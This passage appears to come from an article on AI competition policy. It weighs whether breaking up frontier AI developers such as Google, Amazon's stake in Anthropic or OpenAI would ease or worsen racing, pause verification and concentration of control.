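Supporters of breakups want to prevent any one company from having so much influence over an important technology. A larger number of independent developers would give customers and governments alternatives if one firm abused its position. Rivals could expose that firm's mistakes, and employees who disagreed with it could work elsewhere. A secret agreement is also harder to keep among eight firms than among four.

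The opposing argument is that with more developers near the frontier, more of them would fear falling behind. Baasch calls leapfrogging a blessing, but Felstead considers it part of the danger. A pause would also become harder to verify. If every firm has to check every other, four firms need six mutual checks and eight need 28.

Specifying which companies would be split resolves part of this dispute. Separating Google's models from its cloud, or making Amazon sell its stake in Anthropic, would leave the number of frontier developers unchanged. Either step might even slow the race, because a developer without a rich parent or investor would have less to spend. But that developer could also become more anxious for sales and quicker to release a model that needed more testing.

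Splitting OpenAI into two developers would add a competitor, at least for a while. Both could start with copies of the same model, but they would have to divide the chips and researchers. Each would have to pay the full fixed cost of its next model with about half the revenue. One might fall behind or seek a buyer, and the market could end up with as many frontier firms as before the split.

The existing firms are already racing, which weakens the objection that a breakup would start a race. The objection still applies to a horizontal split, which would make coordination harder without lowering the cost of a frontier model. It applies much less to separating cloud providers from developers or ending investors' stakes in developers, because those changes would disperse control over money and computing power without creating another company that has to win the race to survive.
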